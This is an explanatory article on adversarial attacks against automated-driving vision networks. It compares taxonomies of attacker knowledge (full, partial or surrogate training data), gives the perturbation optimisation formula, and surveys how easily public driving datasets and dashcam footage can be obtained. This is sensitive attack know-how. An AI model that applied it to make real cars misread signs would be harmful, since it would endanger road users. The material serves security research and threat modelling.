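# What attackers of driving vision know about the training data: full access, partial access, or images from the same distribution

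## Background: where data enters an attack on a driving camera

Automated vehicles sense their surroundings with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and laser scanners (LiDAR). Neural networks process the camera images to identify signs and other objects and to locate the road. An adversarial attack on such a network is a deliberate change to its input, usually small or inconspicuous, that makes the output wrong. To compute the change, an attacker normally needs a model and some images. These images may be the developer's full training set, part of it, or merely similar images photographed from a car or downloaded from a public dataset. How much the attack's effectiveness drops from one case to the next matters in practice, because anyone can photograph traffic even if the manufacturer keeps its training set secret.

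Some driving tasks rely on the camera alone. In *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out that a LiDAR cannot correct a misread sign because only the camera image contains the sign's information. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which presents an infrared attack on sign classifiers, says that lane detection and traffic-light recognition also often rely on cameras alone.

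### Driving vision and its training data

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the vision system as a pipeline. Sensors record the surroundings, and software filters, synchronises and sometimes fuses the recordings. Machine-learning models then interpret the recordings, and the result goes to planning and control. The network under attack, called the victim model, is one of these machine-learning models and usually does one of three jobs.

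Classification is the simplest task. The network receives a small image of one sign and outputs a probability for each class of sign. The standard research dataset, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), has 43 classes, and its signs measure between 15 × 15 and 222 × 193 pixels (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012, *Man vs. Computer*). In detection, the network receives the whole camera frame and has to locate each object before it can name it. A sign-recognition system typically runs a detector first, then a classifier on whatever the detector finds. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes for street scenes and uses 19 of them in its benchmark.

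All three kinds of network learn from labelled examples. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes supervised learning as giving labelled data to a training algorithm, which optimises the model to minimise a loss function. The loss is a number that is small when the output agrees with the label and large when it does not, and training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss over the training images is low. Labelling is slow. Annotating and checking one finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average, and the training set has 2,975 of them.

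A probability distribution over images makes some kinds of image likely and others practically impossible, and a dataset is a finite sample from it. Nobody can write down this distribution for street scenes. In practice, the developer's method of collecting data determines it. Stallkamp and colleagues extracted their signs from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs, discarded signs with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. That left 51,840 images. If they had driven another ten hours on similar roads in the same months, with the same camera and the same rules, they would have collected different images from the same distribution. Such images would be ideal surrogate data, because they come from the training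 distribution but are not in the training set.

Thirty images of one sign taken from one approaching car are not independent samples. Stallkamp and colleagues therefore put all images of a given physical sign into the same subset when they divided the data into training and test sets. They note that the two sets could not otherwise count as independent. For the same reason, a thousand photographs of one stop sign give an attacker a much poorer sample than a thousand photographs of different stop signs.

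The training distribution also differs somewhat from the environment distribution, which is the distribution of images the camera meets on the road. Cordts and colleagues recorded in 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. A snow-covered street is therefore very unlikely under their training distribution, but fairly likely in Germany in January. Smaller shifts can also affect a network's score. When they trained a network on their 500 validation images, it scored 3.8 percentage points better on test images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. Further tests supported their guess that the softer light of cloudy days caused the difference.

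### Perturbations and attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an image to mislead a network, and the changed image is an adversarial example. A person still recognises a stop sign in it, but the network outputs something else. NIST classifies this as an evasion attack, which targets a trained model, rather than a poisoning attack, in which the adversary tampers with the training data. The attackers considered here at most read the training data and never alter it.

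In a digital attack, the adversary alters pixel values directly, which requires access to the image after the camera has recorded it. In a physical attack, the adversary alters the scene or the light on its way to the sensor. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) lists printed patterns on the sign, semi-transparent stickers over the camera, and projectors or lasers. The same physical perturbation has to work as the car approaches and the angle and light change, so researchers optimise it over many varied views of the same object. Some create these views by rotating, scaling and brightening images in software. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the best-known attack on sign classifiers, by Eykholt and colleagues, also uses photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. The physical attacker therefore wants images to make the perturbation work under varied conditions, a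 reason unrelated to how the developer trained the network.

Attacks are also commonly divided by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has little or none of this information, though some can query the model before the attack by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes a strict black-box setting, in which the attacker has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients and sends no queries. The attacker instead computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate model, in the hope that it will also fool the victim. Success in fooling the victim this way is called transfer.

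Sources differ on how these terms apply to training data. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, and its intermediate, "gray-box" attackers may hold data "distributed identically to the training data". "Black-box" does not always mean that the attacker knows nothing. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a black-box attacker who can neither see nor query the victim model but has the dataset on which its developer trained it. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from the company neurocat and Volkswagen, avoids this confusion by treating model knowledge and data knowledge as separate dimensions. Under that convention, "white-box" and "black-box" describe only knowledge of the model, and what images the attacker holds is a separate question.

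### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most attacks, digital or physical, are attempts to solve some version of one problem. In the form that Assion and colleagues give it, with d for the perturbation, it reads:

minimise over d:  (1/N) · Σ loss(F(x_i + d), target_i),  where the sum runs from i = 1 to N and the size of d is at most ε

Take an attacker who wants a classifier to label stop signs as 80 km/h speed limits. The symbols then have the following meanings.

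- F is the trained network. It receives an image and outputs one probability per class.
- x_1 to x_N are N photographs of stop signs.
- d is the perturbation, an array of the same shape as an image, which the attacker adds pixel by pixel. There is one d for all N photographs.
- target_i is the output that the attacker wants for photograph i. Here it is always "speed limit 80".
- loss measures how far the output is from the target. It can be the same function that the developer used in training, with the attacker's target in place of the true label.
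- ε is the bound on the size of d. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the attacker measures size by the largest single change, ε = 15 means that no colour value may move by more than 15 steps.

A common loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the target class. Suppose N = 3 and one perturbation raises the probability of "speed limit 80" to 0.9 on the first photograph, 0.5 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The losses are about 0.11, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average is 1.26. Another perturbation reaches 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, for an average loss of 0.46. This second perturbation is the better solution to the optimisation because it works tolerably on all three photographs, although it does worse on the first. An attacker with access to the weights of F can find such a perturbation by following the gradient, the direction in which a small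 change in d lowers the average loss fastest. An attacker with no specific target raises the loss for the correct label instead.

The formula applies to the other tasks with little change. In segmentation, the target is a complete label map, and the loss is averaged over all pixels. Assion and colleagues analyse an attack of this kind by Metzen and colleagues, which has two variants. In the first, the attacker wants every image to yield the same fixed map, such as one of an empty street. In the second, the attacker wants to remove the pedestrians from the map and leave the rest unchanged. For a patch or sticker, the attacker also requires d to be zero outside a limited area.

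With N = 1, the attacker fits the perturbation to a single image and has no reason to expect it to work on the next. Assion and colleagues did this in their demonstrations, where they made a segmentation network enlarge pedestrians or miss them. With a large N, the attacker seeks a universal perturbation, one fixed change that causes errors on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which introduced the term, defines "most images" with respect to a data distribution and computes the perturbation on a finite set of images sampled from it. The attacker cannot compute the average over all the images on which the perturbation is supposed to work, so the average over the N images serves as an estimate.

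On the road, a perturbation must work on the frames that the victim's camera will record after the perturbation is in place. None of these frames exists when the attacker calculates the perturbation, but they will come from the environment distribution, or from the part of it that shows the sign in question. The formula doesn't require x_1 to x_N to be the victim's training images, and an attacker who used training images from sunny streets to prepare for a winter road would be estimating the wrong average.

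### Two slots, and two uses of data

To run the attack, the attacker must choose the model F and the images x_1 to x_N in the formula. Assion and colleagues treat these as separate choices. The model can be the victim model or a surrogate. The images can come from the victim's training data, from surrogate data, or, in some attacks, from data unrelated to the task. The attacker's knowledge does not fully determine these choices, since someone who has the complete training set may still decide to optimise on other images.

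When F is the victim model itself, the only data the attacker supplies are the images in the sum. Metzen and colleagues, for example, had white-box access to the segmentation model they attacked and used its whole training set as x_1 to x_N.

When F is a surrogate model, somebody has to train it first, so data enter the attack a second time. The clearest example comes from outside driving. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the commercial image-recognition services of four cloud companies, whose models and training data they could not see. For object classification, they trained surrogate models on ten classes from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, with roughly 500 images per class. For gender classification, they used 10,000 pictures of faces, half male and half female. They call these training images the surrogate dataset. They then computed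 perturbations on 200 "seed images" for each task, using 180 combinations of surrogate model, training method and attack algorithm to produce 36,000 adversarial examples. The amount of data the attacker had therefore depends on its use, with thousands of images for training the surrogates and 200 for computing the perturbations.

The two sets of images also serve different purposes, so they should be judged by different standards. The images used to train the surrogate model should make it resemble the victim, so Mao and colleagues write that the distribution of these images should approximate that of the victim's training data. The optimisation images, which are those in the sum, should resemble what the camera will record during the attack. One collection of images can serve both purposes as long as the training and environment distributions agree. Once they differ, the best images for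 training a surrogate may not be the best for optimising a universal perturbation.

The two uses also differ in whether they need labels. Training a surrogate model requires labelled images, and if no public dataset is suitable, someone has to annotate them at roughly the cost of annotating Cityscapes. An attacker who can query the victim model can use its answers as labels instead. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute model this way in an early black-box attack on a GTSRB classifier, which Pavlitska and colleagues describe. The images used to optimise a targeted attack need no true labels, because the attacker chooses the target outputs. Even in Metzen's vanishing-pedestrian variant, where the target differs from image to image, the researchers built each target from the network's own predictions.

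Experimenters can vary one use of data while holding the other fixed. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports transfer between the same set of image classifiers with 10,000 optimisation images and with 500, so any difference must come from the images used to optimise the perturbation. Another experiment could keep those images fixed and train the surrogate model on more or fewer of the victim's own training images, changing how much training data the two models share. When a paper describes its attacker as having "the training data" without further detail, it may mean either use or both.

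An attacker can benefit from training images without seeing them by downloading a pretrained image classifier. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* treats access to one or several such classifiers as a common assumption. The attacker then only needs to find the optimisation images.

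## Three degrees of data knowledge, defined and told apart

Set notation makes the three cases of data knowledge precise. Let S be the victim's training set, a finite set of image-label pairs. Let p be the training distribution and A the set the attacker holds.

- With full training data, A = S.
- With partial training data, A is a non-empty proper subset of S. Every pair in A is also in S, but S contains others.
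- With surrogate data, A and S have no image in common, and the images in A come from a distribution q that resembles p. In the ideal case, q = p.

Suppose a developer trained a sign classifier on 40,000 labelled images. A supplier who kept a copy of the whole set has full training data, and a former employee who left with 4,000 of the images has partial training data. Someone who took their own images along similar roads with a similar camera has surrogate data.

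Anyone with both sets can check whether A is a subset of S by comparing files. No such check exists for q = p, so a claim that two datasets come from the same distribution has to be based on how the two parties collected them.

In practice, the attacker's collection A often lies partly inside the victim's training set S and partly outside it. If the former employee adds 16,000 photographs of their own to the 4,000 stolen ones, the stolen images make up 10% of S and 20% of A. A paper that reports "20% overlap" should therefore specify which set the percentage refers to.

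Surrogate data can also contain near-duplicates of the training images. Stallkamp and colleagues discarded some video frames when they compiled GTSRB. An attacker who obtained those frames would hold no image from the dataset, so by the definition above they would have surrogate data. Yet the frames show the same signs, filmed from the same car on the same approach. To compare training data and surrogate data fairly, an experimenter has to separate A from S by physical sign or by drive, as Stallkamp and colleagues did for their training and test sets.

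The definitions depend on what data the attacker holds, whether or not the attacker knows the victim's model was trained on it. Someone may have downloaded GTSRB, for example, without knowing that the victim's developer used it for training. Any benefit from the shared images is the same either way, but an attacker who is unaware of the match cannot use that fact to plan the attack.

### The two options of Assion and colleagues

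Assion and colleagues propose a taxonomy with only two options for data knowledge. The attacker has "training data" if the "full or at least a significant part" of it is available. Otherwise the attacker has "surrogate data", which means they cannot directly access the original images but can collect others. Assion and colleagues regard surrogate data as the minimum for automated driving.

Merging full and partial training data into one option suits their aim of generating many attacks by recombining building blocks, because an attacker runs the same calculation over 40,000 training images as over 20,000. It is less suitable for measuring how much each image helps the attacker. They also give no threshold for "significant". An attacker with 400 of the 40,000 images fits neither option, because 400 images are hardly a significant part and the surrogate option rules out direct access to any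 of the originals.

Assion and colleagues also define surrogate data by the distribution of the victim model's environment, while the definition above uses the training distribution. The two definitions agree only if the developer's training images represent the road well. Qayyum, Usama and colleagues (2019), in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles*, call it a flawed assumption that training data and real-world data share one distribution. Photographs of snowy German streets, for instance, fit Assion and colleagues' definition but are a poor substitute for the Cityscapes training images.

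The images that the attacker feeds into the attack are a separate choice, which Assion and colleagues call the data basis. The options include training data, surrogate data and "no data", which does not appear under data knowledge. The name "no data" is slightly misleading, since the attack still uses images, just not ones sampled from the task's distribution.

A scheme from the previous year covers the attacker with 400 images. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, abbreviated FAIL: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. For instances, which are the labelled training examples available to the attacker, they tell experimenters to ask whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known part is enough to train a robust classifier. They also include an attacker who has none of the original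 examples and trains on independently collected samples.

This covers all three degrees and replaces the vague word "significant" with a practical test: a part of the training set is large enough if an attacker can train a good surrogate model on it. Suciu and colleagues also explain that a subset or an approximation of the training set can leave gaps in the input space that the victim's training data fill. An adversarial example that exploits such a gap works on the surrogate model but fails on the victim, so the attacker overestimates how well the attack will work.

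### Knowledge as a list of four items

Another common approach writes the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, an ordered list with one place for each component. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use the tuple (D, X, f, w). For a sign classifier, the four places have these meanings:

- D is the training data, which they define as pairs of an input and its label.
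- X is the set of features, meaning the form in which the model receives its input. For images, these are the pixels.
- f is the learning algorithm, together with the objective that it minimises.
- w stands for the parameters, or weights, that training produced.

A hat over a letter marks limited knowledge of that component. Demontis and colleagues describe a white-box attacker, who has (D, X, f, w), and a black-box attacker, who has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The black-box attacker has a surrogate dataset D̂, "ideally sampled from the same underlying data distribution", and trains a surrogate model f̂ on it to get the weights ŵ. This attacker knows that the inputs are pixels and cannot query the victim. Demontis and colleagues consider this the most realistic model of an attack.

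The notation comes from *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), an earlier work by two of the same researchers. Assion and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for their taxonomy. *Wild Patterns* distinguishes several grades of limited knowledge. In one, the attacker knows the type of model but not the training data or the weights, written (D̂, X, f, ŵ). In another, the attacker does not know the type of model either, written (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).

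Each of the four entries in the tuple can have a hat or not, which gives 16 versions. Eight remain if the attacker of an image classifier always knows X. Two of these matter for driving, although neither paper singles them out. An attacker with (D, X, f̂, ŵ) has the complete training set but knows nothing about the model, which may happen when a developer trains on a public dataset. An attacker with (D̂, X, f, w) has copied the weights from a device but has never seen a training image.

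The four items are not independent. Someone who knows D and f can repeat the training and obtain weights similar to w, though not identical, because training usually involves random choices. Someone who has only D̂ can at best estimate w, even with perfect knowledge of f. An attacker who has w does not necessarily have D, although some attacks try to reconstruct training data from a model.

The tuple contains either D or D̂, so it has no symbol for a subset of D. Representing partial training data would require a fifth letter or a number attached to D.

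Biggio and Roli argue that no attacker has zero data knowledge, because anyone who attacks a classifier knows its task and therefore what kind of data its developer used. For example, an attacker of a sign recogniser knows that the training set D contains pictures of traffic signs, even without having any of D. *SoK*, a 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, mentions a related form of knowledge when it lists access to "a summary, a portion, or all of the training data". A summary might be a table of how many images each class has. An attacker cannot compute a perturbation from such a table, but can use it to guide the collection of surrogate data.

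### Quality and quantity

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed treatment of the attacker's data in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They sort the attacks by four properties: whether the attacker can query the victim model, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data, which they call auxiliary data.

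Quality has three levels, depending on how far the attacker's distribution overlaps with the victim's in its images and its labels.

- "No overlap" means that neither images nor labels match.
- "Partial overlap" means that some do. Suya and colleagues consider this the best description of a victim whose training data include some public datasets.
- "Complete overlap" means that the attacker has the victim's training data or a sample from the same distribution.

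Quantity has two levels, enough data to train a useful model or too little. One suggestion is that attackers could count the data as enough if a surrogate trained on them has an accuracy within some percentage of the victim's, but the percentage is left unspecified.

Suya and colleagues' terms do not match the three degrees defined above. Their "partial overlap" refers to distributions, whereas partial training data refers to shared images. Full training data, the former employee's random tenth of it, and ideal surrogate data all count as complete overlap, because they all have the same distribution as S. Suya and colleagues justify this by saying that distributions are more fundamental than the datasets sampled from them. This may well be right, but it assumes an answer to whether the victim's exact images are more useful to an attacker than fresh ones. Their table therefore cannot show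 whether attacks with the original images do better than attacks with equivalent ones.

The table does show where research was missing in 2023. It has six rows, one for each combination of data quality and quantity, and four columns, one for attackers without queries and three for attackers who receive progressively more detailed answers to their queries. Of the 24 cells, 12 are empty because Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for them. These include all eight cells for attackers who have plenty of data from a distribution with partial or no overlap. Suya and colleagues call this perhaps the most relevant scenario in practice, since an attacker can usually gather many somewhat similar images but probably cannot sample from the private training distribution. Researchers had explored complete overlap without queries the most.

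### What data knowledge does not include

An attacker may combine any degree of data knowledge with other kinds of knowledge and power. The most obvious is model knowledge, which can be complete when data knowledge is poor, or the reverse, as in the two mixed tuples above.

Query access is harder to classify. Assion and colleagues treat it as part of model knowledge. They define four black-box levels below the white-box level, in which the attacker sees the class probabilities, sees the output for only a limited number of inputs, sees only the final label, or sees nothing. Suya and colleagues give query access its own category. The current NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists it among the attacker's capabilities. Queries don't count as training data in any of these schemes. A query shows how the victim model responds to an image the attacker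 already has.

Knowledge of the label set means knowing which classes the victim can output. An attacker can get it without any images, for example from a manual that lists the signs a car recognises. Even thousands of surrogate images may not reveal the classes, because developers can group the same signs differently. One developer may give every speed limit its own class, while another may use a single class for all speed limits and read the number with a second network. An attack with the target "speed limit 80" makes sense only against the first system. The training labels would show which system the attacker faces. Suya and colleagues include the match between label sets in their measure of data quality, so a low grade on their scale can mean the wrong images, the wrong classes or both.

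Poisoning requires the ability to alter the training data, which is separate from the ability to read it. Papernot and colleagues rank attacks on the training phase from weaker to stronger: reading the data, injecting new examples, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the learning algorithm. An attacker with one of these abilities does not necessarily have the weaker ones. For example, a person who uploads mislabelled sign photographs to a public collection can inject data without seeing what else the developer used. Vassilev and colleagues class control of the training data as a capability and access to it as knowledge. They note that read-only access can still be crucial for stronger attacks. They also treat control over labels separately, since an attacker may be able to insert an image but not to decide how the developer labels it.

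### Whether "white-box" includes the training data

Authors agree that an attacker with the architecture, the weights and the training data is a white-box attacker, but they disagree about how to classify almost every other attacker. The table applies four sets of definitions to the same four attackers, none of whom can query the victim. Some entries are inferred from the general wording of a definition because the source does not discuss that exact attacker.

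| What the attacker has | Assion and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, weights and training data | White-box, with training data | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| Architecture and weights, but no training data | White-box, with surrogate data | Grey-box | Grey-box or white-box, depending on the chapter | White-box |
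| Training data, but neither architecture nor weights | Black-box, with training data | Grey-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Similar images, but neither architecture nor weights | Black-box, with surrogate data | Grey-box | Grey-box | Black-box |

The NIST taxonomy is inconsistent about the attacker in the second row. Its general definitions give an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as an example of grey-box knowledge. Its chapter on evasion attacks refers back to those definitions, but describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, without mentioning data. In practice, knowing the architecture and parameters is often enough, because an attacker with the weights can compute the gradients for an attack from any suitable image.

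The third row shows the widest disagreement. Papernot and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has some information about the model "or its original training data", so someone with only the training data qualifies. Assion and colleagues would call the same person a full black-box attacker with training data. The same successful attack could therefore be reported as white-box in one paper and black-box in another.

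Even the same researchers do not always use the same word for the same tuple. Biggio and Roli call an attacker with the tuple (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) grey-box, while Demontis and colleagues, who include both Biggio and Roli, call such an attacker black-box. The earlier paper allows some feedback from the victim and the later one excludes it, but the tuple does not show this difference.

Suciu and colleagues had already complained that black-box attackers have inconsistent capabilities across papers. To fix this, they describe each kind of knowledge separately, as Assion and colleagues do. Before comparing the results of a "white-box" or "grey-box" paper on traffic signs with another's, a reader should therefore check which images the researchers used to train the surrogate model, if there was one, and which they used to optimise the perturbation.

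### Hard cases

#### A victim with some public training data

Suppose a developer trains on 40,000 images from a public dataset and 160,000 private images from its own test cars. An attacker who downloads the public dataset has partial training data: 20% of the training set, with nothing from the test cars. A random 20% of all 200,000 images would also be partial training data, but it would be a much better sample because it would show the roads and cameras of both sources in the right proportions. A description of partial training data therefore has to state both what fraction is known and how that part was selected.

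Training in stages complicates the case further. Many developers begin with a network that has already learned general patterns from a large collection such as ImageNet, then adapt it to their own task, a step called fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, S includes the ImageNet pictures, so anyone who downloads them has partial training data for a sign recogniser, even with no pictures of signs. Defining S separately for each stage is more useful. Most people use "the victim's training data" to mean the set from the last stage, which contains the signs.

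#### Images without labels

Demontis and colleagues define the training data as pairs of inputs and labels, and Suciu and colleagues also use labelled instances. An attacker who copies every training image but none of the labels therefore does not have full knowledge. The missing labels matter little for a sign classifier, since anyone can label a cropped picture of a stop sign at a glance, but they matter much more for segmentation.

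Missing labels matter for training a surrogate model, but an unlabelled copy is as good as the original for optimising a targeted perturbation. The survey by Suya and colleagues also includes an attack that uses limited unlabelled data from the victim's distribution to improve query-based attacks.

#### Images that the victim has labelled

An attacker with query access can photograph 1,000 signs, submit the photographs to the victim model and record its answers. Biggio and Roli include this possibility in their description of surrogate data. The answers add to the attacker's model knowledge, but the photographs are still surrogate data because they were not in the training set.

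The victim's answers differ from human labels when it makes mistakes. If it reads a dirty "30" as "80", the attacker's dataset contains a "30" labelled "80". This suits the attacker, who wants a surrogate model that imitates the victim, mistakes included, rather than a good sign recogniser. The answers also reveal part of the label set, namely the classes that the victim assigned to at least one photograph. Suya and colleagues avoid counting such gains twice by grading only the data that the attacker has before any queries.

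#### An attacker who owns the same car

Buying the car does not give the owner the manufacturer's training data. It may give the owner query access, since a dashboard that displays the current speed limit reveals the label for every sign the car passes. It may also give access to the weights, if the owner can read them from the hardware. Suya and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the model runs on the attacker's hardware but inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor. The attacker can query the model as often as they like but cannot see its parameters.

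An owner who can record from the car's cameras gets better surrogate data. The images are taken with the right lens, mounting height and colour processing, on roads where the victim will drive, so they are good samples from the environment distribution. Whether they also match the training distribution depends on what the manufacturer collected. If the manufacturer trains on recordings from customers' cars, it may have used some of the owner's drives. The owner would then hold a small part of the training set, probably without knowing which part.

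#### Dashcam video from another country

An attacker targeting a car in Germany may have only American dashcam video. None of it is in the training set, so what matters is how far its distribution q is from the training distribution p. The NIST glossary calls data "out-of-distribution" if it was collected at a different time from the training data, possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. American video meets this description, but so would photographs taken a year later on the same German route as the training data. The term is too broad to distinguish good surrogate data from bad.

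The answer also depends on the victim's task. For a network that marks cars and pedestrians, the American video shows the right classes in somewhat different surroundings. For a sign classifier, many of the classes are missing. German speed limit signs, for example, are round with a red border, while American ones are white rectangles with black lettering. The same video could therefore be high-quality data for attacking one network in the car and low-quality data for attacking another.

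Suya and colleagues would classify this attacker as having a sufficient quantity of data with partial overlap, one of the categories in which they found no published attacks. Under the taxonomy of Assion and colleagues, the video does not qualify as surrogate data in the attacker's knowledge, because it does not come from the victim's environment. It could still serve as the data basis, since those images only have to be related to the task. An attacker with only foreign video thus knows less than the minimum that Assion and colleagues set for driving.

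## The argument that traffic images are the minimum

Assion and colleagues justify their minimum for driving in half a sentence, saying that the adversary "can always easily gather images or videos of traffic situations". They do not spell out the argument, but it needs steps like these.

1. Traffic is publicly visible, and images of it are cheap.
2. The images an attacker gathers come from the environment distribution.
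3. The victim's training data came from nearly the same distribution.
4. Every attacker therefore has surrogate data, and no threat model should grant less.

A threat model is a defender's statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The argument is that because attackers can get traffic images, a defender should assume they have them. This is reasonable only if the images are so easy to get that a defender can't count on an attacker lacking them.

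Assion and colleagues define surrogate data by the victim's environment, so their conclusion does not need the third premise. That premise supports the stronger conclusion that an attacker who has to train a surrogate model can use their own images in place of the victim's training images.

### How easily an attacker gets traffic images

The cheapest way to get traffic images is to film them with a phone behind a windscreen. Stallkamp and colleagues built GTSRB from ten hours of video that showed 2,416 different signs, or about 240 per hour, so an attacker could record as many in a few days of driving without repeating roads.

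Downloading takes even less effort. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which proposes a design process for urban driving datasets, cites a 2024 survey that counted 265 of them. Several large additions have appeared since. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) presents KITScenes, recorded in Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) indexes YouTube videos of ordinary city driving. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses footage that the data supplier NATIX is releasing in stages. The table lists these with some older and better-known collections.

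| Dataset | Where recorded | Footage | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.6 hours | 6 cameras, LiDAR, radar |
| Waymo Open (Perception) | Three US areas | 11.3 hours | 5 cameras, LiDAR |
| Zenseact Open | 14 European countries | 9.7 hours | 1 camera, LiDAR |
| BDD100K | United States | 1,111 hours | Front camera |
| D²-City | Six Chinese cities | About 100 hours | Dashcam |
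| nuPlan | Three US cities and Singapore | 1,200 hours, with sensor data for a tenth of the scenes | 8 cameras, LiDAR |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV (2025) | 25 countries | About 1,700 hours | 7 cameras, LiDAR, radar |
| KITScenes (2026) | Three German cities | 11.8 hours | 9 cameras, LiDAR, radar |
| NATIX (from 2026) | 28 countries | 100 hours public, at least 2,000 planned | Several cameras |
| CROWD (2026) | 238 countries and territories | 36,204 hours | Mostly dashcams |

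*Towards Safer Cities* lists the truck datasets TruckScenes (2025) and TruckDrive (2026), though Schwarzkopf and colleagues note that TruckDrive's makers had released no data at the time of writing.

Most of these collections are open to anyone who registers. Alam and colleagues checked 26 driving datasets in March 2026 and confirmed that the public can get 23 of them by open download, registration or accepting a licence. Their own release lists YouTube identifiers with start and end times rather than including the videos, but anyone can look up those still online. The researchers downloaded 82,427 of the 82,484 videos.

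Some licences are strict but hard to enforce. The licence for NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a 2026 subset of about 1,100 clips, permits use only for a licensee's internal development of automated vehicles and driver assistance with NVIDIA technology. Users may not pass the data on and must destroy their copies when the agreement expires after twelve months. These terms clearly exclude an attack on another company's sign recogniser, but users accept them with a click, and NVIDIA has little chance of seeing what they later compute on the images. The terms are more likely to stop a university security group, which has to publish its methods, than a criminal.

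Besnier and colleagues, by contrast, describe driving data as expensive to collect, bound by privacy requirements and impossible to scrape at will. But they were training video generators with up to 9 billion parameters, for which they consider even 5,500 hours of footage a small corpus. When they restricted a smaller model to 55 hours, a hundredth of the footage, its validation loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. This result doesn't show how many images an attacker needs, because generating video is a different task from attacking a classifier. It does suggest that the scarcity they describe affects only uses that need far more than a few days of recording.

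The law can also restrict the recording itself. China regulates surveying and mapping, and European data-protection law covers footage in which people are identifiable. Legitimate publishers take these obligations seriously. NATIX blurs faces and number plates, Schwarzkopf and colleagues anonymise their images, and Alam and colleagues make whoever retrieves the videos responsible for copyright, privacy and data protection. Someone who plans to make a car misread a stop sign has already accepted a much larger legal risk. Rules on new recordings also don't remove the images already in circulation, which include D²-City and Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, a Chinese dataset that Pavlitska and colleagues list with about 100,000 images and 221 classes of sign. Legal limits make collection slower and riskier, especially for companies with a fleet and a reputation to protect, but attackers can still obtain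 traffic images.

The supply is uneven, however. In the collection by Alam and colleagues, 1% of the localities account for 69% of the hours, and about half of the localities have only one video segment. About 86% of the videos show only daytime driving. An attacker who needs images of one small town at night will probably have to go there and record them.

Labels are also harder to get than images. Alam and colleagues supply the output of an automatic detector, whose 80 classes include stop signs and traffic lights but no other signs. When one of them checked 480 frames by hand, the detector had found 75% of the objects in eight relevant classes and only 31% of the traffic lights. Assion and colleagues speak of gathering images, not annotating them, so their argument does not show that every attacker has a labelled training set. For traffic signs, public datasets supply many of the missing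 labels. The survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists labelled collections from Germany, Sweden, Belgium, the United States and China, and a worldwide one with 313 classes.

### Whether the images match what the car's camera records

An image depends on the scene and on everything that turns the scene into the pixels the network receives: windscreen, lens, sensor, colour processing and compression. An attacker who drives the victim's routes can photograph nearly the same scenes, but the attacker's images will still have a different distribution from the victim's unless the cameras and their processing match.

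Public datasets differ considerably in this respect. Schwarzkopf and colleagues compare nine of them. The six cameras of nuScenes have 8.4 megapixels in total, and the nine of KITScenes have 72.5. KITScenes uses global shutters, which expose the whole image at once. The other eight use rolling shutters, which expose one row after another and so distort objects that move quickly across the frame. Most publishers compress each image as a JPEG, while NVIDIA uses the video format H.264. TruckDrive's cameras have clear pixels in place of the usual green ones, so their raw colours differ from those of an ordinary camera.

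The lens alone can change how much detail an attacker's images contain. NVIDIA's recording cars have a wide front camera that covers 120 degrees and a telephoto front camera that covers 30. Their seven cameras together produce 14.5 megapixels, or about two megapixels each, which corresponds to an image roughly 1,920 pixels wide. A sign 60 cm across and 50 metres ahead takes up about 0.69 degrees of the view. If the pixels are spread evenly over the angle, the wide camera has 16 pixels per degree and records the sign about 11 pixels across, while the telephoto camera has 64 and records it about 44 pixels across. Someone who optimises a sticker on telephoto images may therefore rely on detail that a wide camera does not capture at that distance.

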